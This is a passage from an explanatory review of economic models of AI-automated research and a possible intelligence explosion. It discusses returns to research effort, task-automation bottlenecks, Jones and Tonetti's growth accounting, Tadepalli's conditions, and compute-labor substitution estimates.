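| Image recognition (Epoch AI) | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Data needed to learn by trial and error | 1.6 | |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 | |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but several of the ranges include values below it. The estimates also differ in quality. The one for algorithms in general comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in US programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson warn readers to be especially skeptical of it. The chess programs and logic solvers mostly do not use the neural networks behind current AI.

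Epoch AI's image recognition estimate is more relevant, but it measures the computing power needed to train a system. The loop depends on the computing power needed to run one, since that determines how many AI researchers can run on the available chips. Epoch AI also measured research effort by the number of people publishing in the field, which ignores changes in how skilled or well equipped they were.

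Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is between 1 and 4. This estimate allows for improvements that the efficiency figures don't include. Techniques applied after training might double r, and gaining new abilities, rather than making old ones more efficient, might double it again. These allowances are rough judgments, and without them the case for an explosion is much less clear.

Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 means that doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing. Tadepalli adds a separate condition on how fast AI learns to do new research tasks.

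Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the right value of r only if both have been steady for a while, because in the equation progress takes time to respond to a larger research effort. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have more than doubled each year since late 2022. The calculation underestimates r if progress is still catching up, and overestimates it if progress is slowing toward its long-run rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring returns to research away from steady growth as work still to do, and an explosion would be very far from steady growth. The historical estimates also come from years when researchers' computing power for experiments kept growing, so r could be lower if that growth stopped.

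The value of r also cannot stay above 1 forever. Only so many different programs can run on a given set of chips, and signals can travel through them only so fast, so r must eventually fall to 0. Eth and Davidson see no reason to think that this limit is just above human ability. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, while developers in early 2025 were already using close to 10^26 to train the largest AI systems. If a brain can learn with a hundredth of the computation, training methods may still have much room to improve. But the comparison leaves out whatever computation evolution needed to produce the structure of a newborn's brain.

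### Feedback between fields

A single value of r for software also leaves out how progress in one field can make research in others more productive. AI researchers could design better chips, for example, and better chips could run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of fields linked in this way, and adds the economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two kinds of feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

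Suppose the number of AI researchers depends on software efficiency multiplied by chip performance, and the researchers work on both. Growth then accelerates if the values of r for software and chips add up to more than 1. If each is 0.6, neither field could accelerate alone, but the two together could. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly finds that if companies share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company's research would be.

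Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI did all software research and 5 percent of research tasks in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. This is striking given so little automation outside software, but the timeline depends on recent AI trends continuing in a very different economy. The condition itself is more useful, because it implies that an estimate of r slightly below 1 for software would not settle whether a singularity is possible.

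The skeptics' growth figures also depend on the links between fields. Explosive progress in software would make AI better without necessarily making people richer, since most of the economy depends on progress in other fields, such as drugs, crops and machinery. The growth rate of the whole economy would rise sharply only if better AI also sped up research or production in those fields.

### Why better chips did not start an explosion

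Advances in research have long fed back into further research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes, for example, that engineers use better chips to run better tools for designing chips. Decades of this feedback have not produced explosive growth, so feedback alone is not enough to cause it.

In an earlier report that Eth and Davidson cite, Davidson estimated that r for computing hardware has been about 7 over the long run, and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those figures may be too high, because some of the improvement came from factories gaining practice and growing larger. The true value was probably still far above the threshold of 1, yet hardware improved at a roughly steady rate.

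The equation accounts for this. A high r means that each increase in research effort brings a large improvement, but progress accelerates only if that improvement then increases research effort by a similar proportion. Doubling a chip's speed did not double the number of chip engineers or let each of them do twice as much of every part of the job. The industry had to hire more engineers to keep improving its chips at the same pace, and the labor market limited how many it could hire.

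This is good support for the claim that past computers are a poor guide to AI that can do all the research. It also shows that the argument depends less on the word "labor" than people who make the reply sometimes suggest. If a tool made every human researcher more productive in proportion to A^η, with no limit, research input would be A^η times the number of people. The condition for acceleration would be exactly the same, although no machine had replaced anyone. Past tools did get better as technology improved, and estimates of β already reflect some of that help because they come from researchers who kept getting better equipment. It was not enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

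Replacing human researchers with machines could also fail to raise long-run growth. Suppose machines took over all research, but nobody could build more of them or make them more efficient. The economy would get a one-time increase in research labor, and growth would then fade because the number of researchers would be fixed. In the long run, technology would improve more slowly than it did with a growing population of human researchers.

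The reply requires research labor to be accumulable, to use Erdil and Besiroglu's term. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), total human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the total thinking done by AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as human thinking. AI adds little to total research effort while it does only a small part of the work. Once AI and human effort are similar in size, the total would grow at a rate much closer to AI's.

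Machines that replace researchers would raise growth much more than tools that help them, even without an explosion. At the US ratio of 0.32, a tool that doubles research input once raises technology by about 25 percent once, while research input that doubled every year would eventually raise it by about 25 percent every year. The number of AI systems in use is not evidence that this has begun, because those systems count toward research input here only if they can do the research without waiting for people.

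### More researchers or better ones

Tadepalli objects that the equation reduces all research labor to a single quantity, R. This implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The objection also applies to AI, since a million copies of a mediocre system might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have.

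Eth and Davidson convert quality into quantity by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They also allow for weak early systems, which might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million of them would then do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Converting quality this way is reasonable when a researcher is slow, because more time or more copies can make up for it, but less convincing when the researcher cannot tell which problem is worth solving.

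Copies could also duplicate each other's work. If a thousand of them try the same approach, 999 add little, and λ is low. With λ at 0.5 and η at 1, growth would accelerate only if β were below 0.5. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication among AI researchers than among people, since programs can share all their information and divide up the work. But copies of one program may also have the same blind spots, while human researchers differ from one another. No one has data on research organizations made up entirely of AI, so the value of λ for them is a guess.

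Tadepalli's own solution is to divide research into tasks and let quantity substitute for quality only within a task. More copies can then make up for slow or clumsy work on any task the system can do. People have to do any task that no system can do, however many copies there are.

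## What happens to growth if machines do part of the research

If people still have to do some research tasks, adding more machines eventually helps very little, because how much people can do limits total research output. How soon that happens depends on the share of tasks machines can take over, and on how far extra work on those tasks can make up for a shortage of human work. Many economists who expect AI to speed up growth only slowly rely on this reasoning.

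### The ceiling on research output

Economists put the idea into a task model. A laboratory's work might consist of reading papers, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the data. The model treats machines and people as perfect substitutes within any task a machine can do. The outputs of different tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, so ten times as much data analysis adds little if nobody runs more experiments. Machines can therefore replace people in most tasks while the tasks that still need people limit total output.

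Tadepalli derives how tight the limit is. Suppose machines can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks, there is no limit on machine labor, and L human researchers do everything else. Research output can then be no higher than:

ceiling = L (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Without machines, output is L, so the rest of the expression is the largest possible multiple of what people could do alone. Part of the gain comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the others. If machines take over half the tasks, twice as many people can work on each remaining task, and when σ is 0, output only doubles. When σ is higher, the abundant machine work also makes up for some of the scarce human work. At a σ of 0.61, this multiplies output by about another 3, for a total multiple of 5.9.

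| Share of tasks machines can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 2.1 times |
| Half | 2 times | 2.7 times | 4 times | 5.9 times |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 27 times | 100 times | 366 times |
| 99 percent | 100 times | 720 times | 10,000 times | 134,000 times |

Automating the last tasks raises the ceiling far more than automating the first ones. At a σ of 0.5, automating the first half of the tasks raises it 4-fold, while going from 90 to 99 percent raises it 100-fold. The value of σ also matters more as automation proceeds. With a quarter of the tasks automated, the ceiling hardly differs between columns, but with 90 percent automated, the highest ceiling is almost 37 times the lowest.

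The human computers at Langley made up at most about an eighth of the laboratory's staff. If a machine had done all their work, for free and in unlimited amounts, Langley's research could have grown by 14 percent at a σ of 0, or by about 41 percent at 0.61, according to the formula. So a machine more than 1,000 times as fast as a person could have had a modest effect on the laboratory's research as a whole. But the formula assumes a fixed list of tasks, so it leaves out research that nobody would have attempted by hand, such as computer weather forecasts.

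Real laboratories also have limited machine labor. Suppose machines can do nine tenths of the tasks and σ is 0.61. If machines add the labor of nine researchers for every human researcher, output is 10 times what the people could produce alone. If they add the labor of 99, output is about 68 times as high, and with 999 it is about 207 times, still well below the ceiling of 366. Adding machines keeps raising output, but each tenfold increase raises it by a smaller factor than the last.

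### How strong the bottlenecks are

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies a similar model to individual research fields. Jones, who co-authored the 2019 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, counts microscopes, telescopes and ordinary computers as machines alongside AI. About a third of research spending goes to things other than labor. If σ is 0.5 and all the machines this money buys became infinitely good at what they already do, a field would progress 2.25 times as fast per dollar. If AI could do only half of the machines' work and the rest still needed equipment like particle accelerators, the field would progress 1.44 times as fast per dollar.

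The gains are much larger if AI also takes over tasks from people. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of the tasks that people now do would raise the pace of research to as much as 4 times its current level, and automating 90 percent would raise it to as much as 225 times. Each figure is the ceiling for a σ of 0.5 multiplied by 2.25, the factor from perfecting the existing machines. All these figures describe the initial jump in progress, before the easier ideas run out.

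Benjamin Jones calls AI transformative if it produces a tenfold acceleration. At a σ of 0.5, AI cannot do this until it takes over about half of the tasks that people do, however intelligent it is. Once it does 80 percent of them, machines about ten times as productive as today's are enough. Some forecasts predict millions of AI geniuses in a data center. In this model, their effect depends more on how much of the research they can do from there than on how intelligent they are.

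The best direct evidence on σ in research comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how a research team's output depends on its individual members in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The tasks were complements in every field, and the median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5. But the study varied the people on a team rather than the machines, and a weak co-author may hold back a paper more, or less, than a slow instrument does.

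As an informal test, Jones also asks whether progress in a field explodes when an important task becomes vastly easier. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything like that much. Similarly, AlphaFold made predicting the shapes of proteins enormously faster, but designing a drug takes many other steps. In the model, if σ were 1 or more, perfecting even one task could make output unlimited, so these examples are good evidence that σ is below 1. They can't show whether it is 0.1 or 0.6, which matters enormously once machines can do most of the work.

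The answer also varies by field. In pure mathematics or software design, nearly all the work is thinking, so AI could take over a very large share of it. In drug development or particle physics, experiments make up much more of the work. Jones adds that the whole economy faces a "double bottleneck," because slow tasks hold back each field and slow fields hold back overall growth.

An acceleration far below tenfold would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year and stayed there for 150 years, living standards would be almost 50 times as high as today, compared with about 15 times at the old rate.

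### Past growth also came from replacing people

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti used the task model to ask how much of US productivity growth since 1950 came from automation. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they set σ at 0.3 and measure productivity as total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital used to produce it.

In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterward because the machine improves faster than a worker would have.

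Measuring this gain requires knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical agency collects that information. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector, then estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. Across private business, the estimated share rose from about 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

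They combined these shares with government data on output, labor and capital, and assumed that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labor costs. By their estimate, machines' productivity at a given task in private business grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's, which barely improved. As Jones and Tonetti point out, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at inverting matrices or writing essays today than one was in 1950.

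They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. The machines would have made up a shrinking share of the economy, and the tasks still done by people would have limited output. They also calculated the effect of stopping automation in 1987 in four industries. The loss ranged from 20 percent of productivity growth in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles.

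This result weakens the usual reply to the skeptics. If Jones and Tonetti are right, earlier machines replaced workers at one task after another, and this produced most productivity growth, but income growth still stayed near 2 percent. AI would then differ from earlier machines only if it took over tasks much faster or eventually took over all of them.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. The 87 percent falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity would have fallen without further automation. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT estimated, machines' lead over people in private business shrinks to 0.1 percentage points a year, and the paper doesn't report how much growth would have been lost in that case. Jones and Tonetti call the ChatGPT measurement "heroic." The results have also changed between versions. In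 *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk Jones and Tonetti gave in February 2026, Balsinde reports a lead of 5 percentage points and says automation accounted for around half of growth.

Their data also cover the economy rather than research. Nobody has done the same accounting for laboratories, so machines may have taken over a larger or smaller share of scientists' tasks than of factory workers'.

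### A slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also use the model for forecasts, adding a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves the machines, and better machines take over more tasks. In the model, research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research.

In one forecast, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people do. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

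The slower forecast comes close to explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback with a number that must exceed 1 for growth to explode, and in this forecast it is 0.95. Growth eventually reaches 19 percent a year, but the weak links slow the transition so much that little of it happens this century. So even if AI raised growth only slightly over the next few decades, the feedback could still be strong.

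In a further variation, 3 percent of tasks always need people. Growth then eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at their own tasks. But when the model follows the private business pattern, growth over the next 75 years is almost the same whether or not machines eventually do every task, so economic statistics from this period could not show which of the two will happen.

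In a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones raised the faster of these forecasts, now called "Moore's Law Everywhere," from nearly 10 percent growth around 2040 to 13 percent. The slower one hardly changed. Jones compares the pace to that of self-driving cars, which finished a desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later. In the abstract of the essay the talk draws on, he writes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over "the vast majority of the weak links."

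### How fast machines will take over the remaining tasks

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) responds to an earlier version of the model, which projected that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040. It accepts the model's accounting of past growth as reasonable but doubts that the model can forecast the effects of AI. One objection is that new ideas in the model improve machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas real companies have strong incentives to work on whatever is holding them back.

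That is a fair criticism of the forecasts, but companies also wanted to automate their most expensive bottlenecks in 1970, and the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year reflects their efforts. Directed research will change the outlook only if AI makes it more effective than it used to be.

The essay also suggests adding digital workers, whose number could grow as companies invest in them. In a task model, these workers help a lot if they can do the tasks that limit output, and much less if they can only do tasks that machines already do cheaply. The disagreement is then about which tasks AI can take over, and when.

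Jones and Tonetti assume that each task is done entirely by a machine or entirely by a person, but many people work on a task with AI. If better AI made people more productive at the weak links, output could grow faster even while those links all still needed a person. This matters because Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by introspection, to fit with the very low figures in their accounting, rather than estimating it.

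Their data also end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, so they contain almost nothing about the current generation of AI. The same model could produce an early explosion if it assumed that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030. The value of σ, which measures how much the human tasks hold back the rest, would then hardly matter because few human tasks would remain. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that will probably need people for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. These may hold back the economy, but neither is a research task, so research could speed up well before the economy does.

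*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how fast AI is taking over office work. Workers evaluated AI on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US labor market. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. Progress was steady across a broad range of tasks, rather than coming in sudden jumps on a few at a time. If the trend continues, leading systems will reach success rates of 88 to 97 percent on most text-based tasks by 2030.

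This is much faster than 1.7 percent a year, but a success rate differs from the share of tasks automated. The forecast is for work of "minimally sufficient quality," and the study left out tasks that a language model could not attempt. Errors also compound when every task is essential. If AI gets each of a project's 20 steps right 95 percent of the time, all 20 will be right only 36 percent of the time unless someone catches the mistakes, which would make checking another weak link.

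### Tasks that depend on one another

The ceiling formula depends on how many tasks machines can do but not on which ones. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) argues that the order of tasks in a workflow also affects the gains from automation. Suppose AI can do five of the ten steps in an analysis. If the five steps are consecutive, a person can hand over the data once and collect the result. If they alternate with human steps, the person has to prepare material for the AI and take over its results five times, which reduces the savings even though the same number of steps is automated. Automating one more step could bring an unusually large gain if it joined two stretches that AI could already do.

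Partial automation may also change what researchers work on. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) model companies that innovate by combining existing ideas. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which favors radical innovations. But it also helps competitors, so rivals overtake a successful product sooner, and long, risky projects pay off less. Under some conditions, a little automation pushes companies toward bolder research, but more automation pushes them back toward small improvements. Innovations then come more often but matter less, and knowledge can grow faster or slower overall. These results come from equations and a simulation, not from data on real companies.

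### An explosion without full automation

When machines do only part of the research, the share of tasks that people still have to do limits how fast it can go. If that share keeps shrinking, the limit keeps rising, and it can rise fast enough for progress to accelerate without ever reaching full automation. Tadepalli works out the conditions under which this happens in AI research, with the number of human researchers and the stock of chips both fixed.

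Tadepalli distinguishes between capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency. As before, a 1 percent improvement in AI technology adds η percent to machine labor. It now also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ (mu) percent, which raises the ceiling by μ/(1−σ) percent. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires the same condition as under full automation, plus a second one for capability:

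- efficiency: λη > β
- capability: λμ/(1−σ) > β

In the long run, research grows at the rate of whichever improves more slowly, the machines' efficiency or their capability. If only efficiency improves fast enough, machine labor becomes abundant, but research is still limited by the tasks that only humans can do. If only capability improves fast enough, that limit rises, but the same chips have to cover more tasks, which leaves too little machine labor to reach it.

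Each condition corresponds to a return like r, and progress accelerates only if both returns are above 1. The return for efficiency is the same 1.07 as before, which is barely above 1 and very uncertain. Tadepalli's central estimate of the return for capability is 3.45, well above 1, but the 95 percent interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22.

The capability estimate starts with data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. Since 2023 the longest horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. Tadepalli then uses the lengths of 96 METR tasks to estimate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

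The estimate would be about the same with an 80 percent success rate, which may suit essential tasks better than 50 percent. It depends only on how fast the horizon grows, and the horizon has grown just as fast at both success rates. A more serious problem is that METR's tasks may not resemble the rest of research. A task can be timed only if it has a clear finish, and the tasks that hold research back, such as deciding which line of work to abandon, may not have one. If the hardest of these are not just longer versions of METR's tasks, the horizon could keep growing without AI getting better at them.

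This forecast differs from the slow one mostly because it assumes faster automation. In Jones and Tonetti's historical data, the share of tasks that need people halves about every 41 years. In Tadepalli's central estimate for AI research, software progress alone would halve that share about every seven months. Both forecasts use the same kind of model, with σ below 1, but they describe different activities, so both could be right. AI research could accelerate while growth in the rest of the economy is still limited by tasks that machines can't yet do.

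Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible inputs. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Only capability was fast enough in 37 percent, only efficiency in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns that the 49 percent figure is not the probability of an explosion. The inputs were drawn from ranges meant to span the published evidence, and many of them are noisy or come from different periods.

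The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24 percent. An explosion occurred in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the slowest fifth.

Researchers disagree widely about this rate. The estimate closest to what the model needs is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions with open-weight AI models, which anyone can download. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, it is a gain of about 3.2 times a year. The lowest estimate, about 9 percent a year, counts only training improvements that help AI systems of any size. Tadepalli's central figure, which pools four estimates, is about 2.5 times a year.

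In the network model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bazzichi and colleagues contrast this result with Jones and Tonetti's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concludes that bottlenecks need not prevent an explosion, but describes the evidence as indirect.

Tadepalli's model leaves out AI that does all the research, and it treats an AI whose judgment is better than any human researcher's as merely more efficient. It also counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they would need to test their ideas. A shortage of computing power for those tests could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

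## The computing power and experiments that research labor needs

Researchers have to test their ideas. A chemist needs a laboratory to do this, an AI researcher needs chips, and both have to wait for results. If a company doubled its research staff, with people or machines, but bought no more equipment, each researcher would have half as much to work with, and the company would probably get less than twice as many results.

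### Two uses for the same chips

In AI research, some chips would run the AI researchers, which read papers, write code and plan experiments. Others supply research compute, the computing power for experiments such as training a small model with a new method to see whether it learns faster. Tadepalli notes that research compute could be a strong complement to research labor.

Running AI researchers may be easier than giving them enough computing power for experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, the word fragments that language models read and write. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a person's working day. At that rate, the chips could run 20 million AI researchers, though this figure could be off by about tenfold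 either way. It assumes that AI as good as the top human researchers would need about as much computing power to run as today's systems. If a company replaced 2,000 human researchers with 20 million AI ones and kept its research compute the same, each AI researcher would have a ten-thousandth of the compute that each person has now.

The company could avoid such an extreme imbalance by using more of its chips for experiments. AI companies already spend heavily on experiments. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only 9.6 percent going to the final training of released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. All three companies spent the rest on experiments and other research,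 including models they never released.

Some experiments also take a long time. Training a leading model can take three months or more. If a company can test an idea only in a full training run, it can test about four ideas in sequence each year, however many researchers it has. It could save time by improving a model it has already trained, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much time these methods can save.

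In other sciences, the scarce input is often a laboratory or a large instrument. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a study of the Diamond Light Source, a British machine that produces intense X-rays. After it opened, nearby scientists' publication output rose relative to that of scientists elsewhere in the country. Some scientists who use AI already report growing backlogs of untested hypotheses.

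### How much extra labor could achieve

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard equation to work out how much a shortage of research compute would matter:

research input = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- K is research compute.
- L is research labor, from people or machines.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between them, and ρ (rho) is another way of expressing it.

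The result takes the place of R in the idea production function. If K and L both start at 1 and only labor increases, the equation gives these multiples of the original pace of research:

| σ | 3.5 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.7 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.1 | 330 | No limit |

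For a modest increase in labor, σ makes little difference unless it is close to 0. With 1,000 times the labor, output doubles if σ is 0.5 and grows 330-fold if σ is 2.58.

Epoch AI raised the objection that a lack of compute could stop a software intelligence explosion early. It cited, as an example, an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labor and capital in US manufacturing. At about that value, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, even with unlimited AI labor.

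Forethought doubts that estimates of σ from manufacturing apply to AI research. The estimates come from data in which the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of more workers rather than smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies find new ways of working that make better use of the plentiful input. Forethought's best guess for σ is between 0.83 and 1, which would allow a large acceleration before compute limited it. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute increases 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. These are judgments, since as of April 2025 nobody had measured σ in AI research.

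### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first such estimate. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the price of renting chips. They assumed that companies do their research as cheaply as possible, which let them estimate σ from how much the companies shifted toward whichever input became cheaper.

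Over this period, computing became much cheaper relative to wages. In the baseline analysis, each 1 percent fall in this relative price went with about 2.6 percent more research compute per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, so compute and labor look like strong substitutes.

The second analysis counts experiments rather than computing power. Researchers may learn little about a large model from testing a small one, so they may have to run experiments close to the size of the leading models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power. On this assumption, the estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

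An example shows why the answer reverses. Suppose the price of computing halves while the leading training runs become ten times as large. An experiment of a fixed size now costs half as much, but one that grows in proportion to the leading training runs costs five times as much. Meanwhile, the company spends a growing share of its research budget on computing.

The company's spending is the same whichever unit is used, but its interpretation changes. If the right unit is the fixed-size experiment, the price fell and the company bought so many more experiments that their share of its spending rose, as happens with a substitute. If the right unit is the larger experiment, the price rose and the company kept buying, as happens with a complement.

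The choice matters because Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for a software intelligence explosion in each case. In the notation of the idea production function, and with all AI progress making AI researchers cheaper to run, the conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, λ must be larger than β, as in the model without research compute.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ(1 − γ) must be larger than β, where γ (gamma) is the weight of research compute.
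- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, so ideas would have to get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, since human researchers could then start an explosion without any help from AI.

They don't choose between their two estimates. The baseline uses better data, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result. The baseline is also less stable. In their checks, its σ ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, falling below 1 when they calculated computing prices differently. The frontier estimates were all below 0.13.

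The frontier version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of frontier-scale experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Using a fixed ratio also puts nearly the same number on both sides of the equation, so the close fit to the data is weak evidence.

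Denain and Wu's figures suggest a very different ratio. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on all other research computing as on final training runs, although the two sources may define training differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if it had stayed constant, but no one has published figures that show how it changed over time.

### Whether experiments can stay small

Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to get larger as the leading models do. Forethought argues that they don't, because the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade without slowing progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects figures that fit this account. The computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the total stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. The lack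 of a slowdown is good evidence against a σ of 0, because if σ were 0, fewer experiments would have meant slower progress. It doesn't show that σ is above 1, because companies were also hiring researchers quickly.

Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But some methods work well only at large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute "mixed" for this reason.

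Better software could also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If a model of a given ability needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Labor and experiments could then grow together, and it would matter much less whether they were complements. Whitfill and Wu point out that this does not help if experiments have to keep pace with the leading models, because the same improvement goes into making those models more capable. A company could avoid this by holding its leading models at one level of ability for a while, but its progress would then consist of reducing the computing power its AI needs rather than making it more capable.

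Even a σ of 1, which sets no upper limit, could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill give research compute a weight of about two-thirds in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). That cuts r, the return to research effort, to about a third of its value. Their central estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, below the threshold of 1.

Whitfill and Wu later helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their 2025 findings inconclusive. It proposes that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If σ is near 0 and a company already has the right balance, doubling either alone would add little, while doubling both would add a lot.

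### How a tool could speed up growth

Computing power could also speed up research without replacing a single researcher. Besiroglu and colleagues study deep learning, the method behind most current AI, as a tool that scientists use. In their model, research depends on both scientists and capital, which here means mainly computers:

dA/dt = δ K^κ S^λ A^(1−β)

S is the number of scientists, K is the capital they use, and κ (kappa) measures how much extra capital helps. Research stops if S is 0. If the number of scientists grows by n percent a year and κ is smaller than β, technology eventually grows by n(κ + λ)/(β − κ) percent a year.

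A higher κ raises growth permanently because people can add to the stock of capital by investing. When computers become more useful in research, companies buy more of them for each scientist. The scientists find more ideas, the economy grows faster, and companies can afford even more computers. With λ at 0.4, β at 0.5 and n at 1, raising κ from 0.03 to 0.21 increases long-run growth from about 0.9 to 2.1 percent a year.

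To estimate κ for deep learning, Besiroglu and colleagues compiled data on 151 models from 2012 to 2021 that classified images or detected objects in them. They compared each model's improvement over earlier ones with the computing power used to train it and the skill of its research team. They measured skill with a neural network that used authors' records to predict a paper's citations and its journal's standing. Doubling the computing power was associated with an 11 to 13 percent faster rate of improvement, and doubling the team's measured skill with a 21 to 23 percent faster rate.

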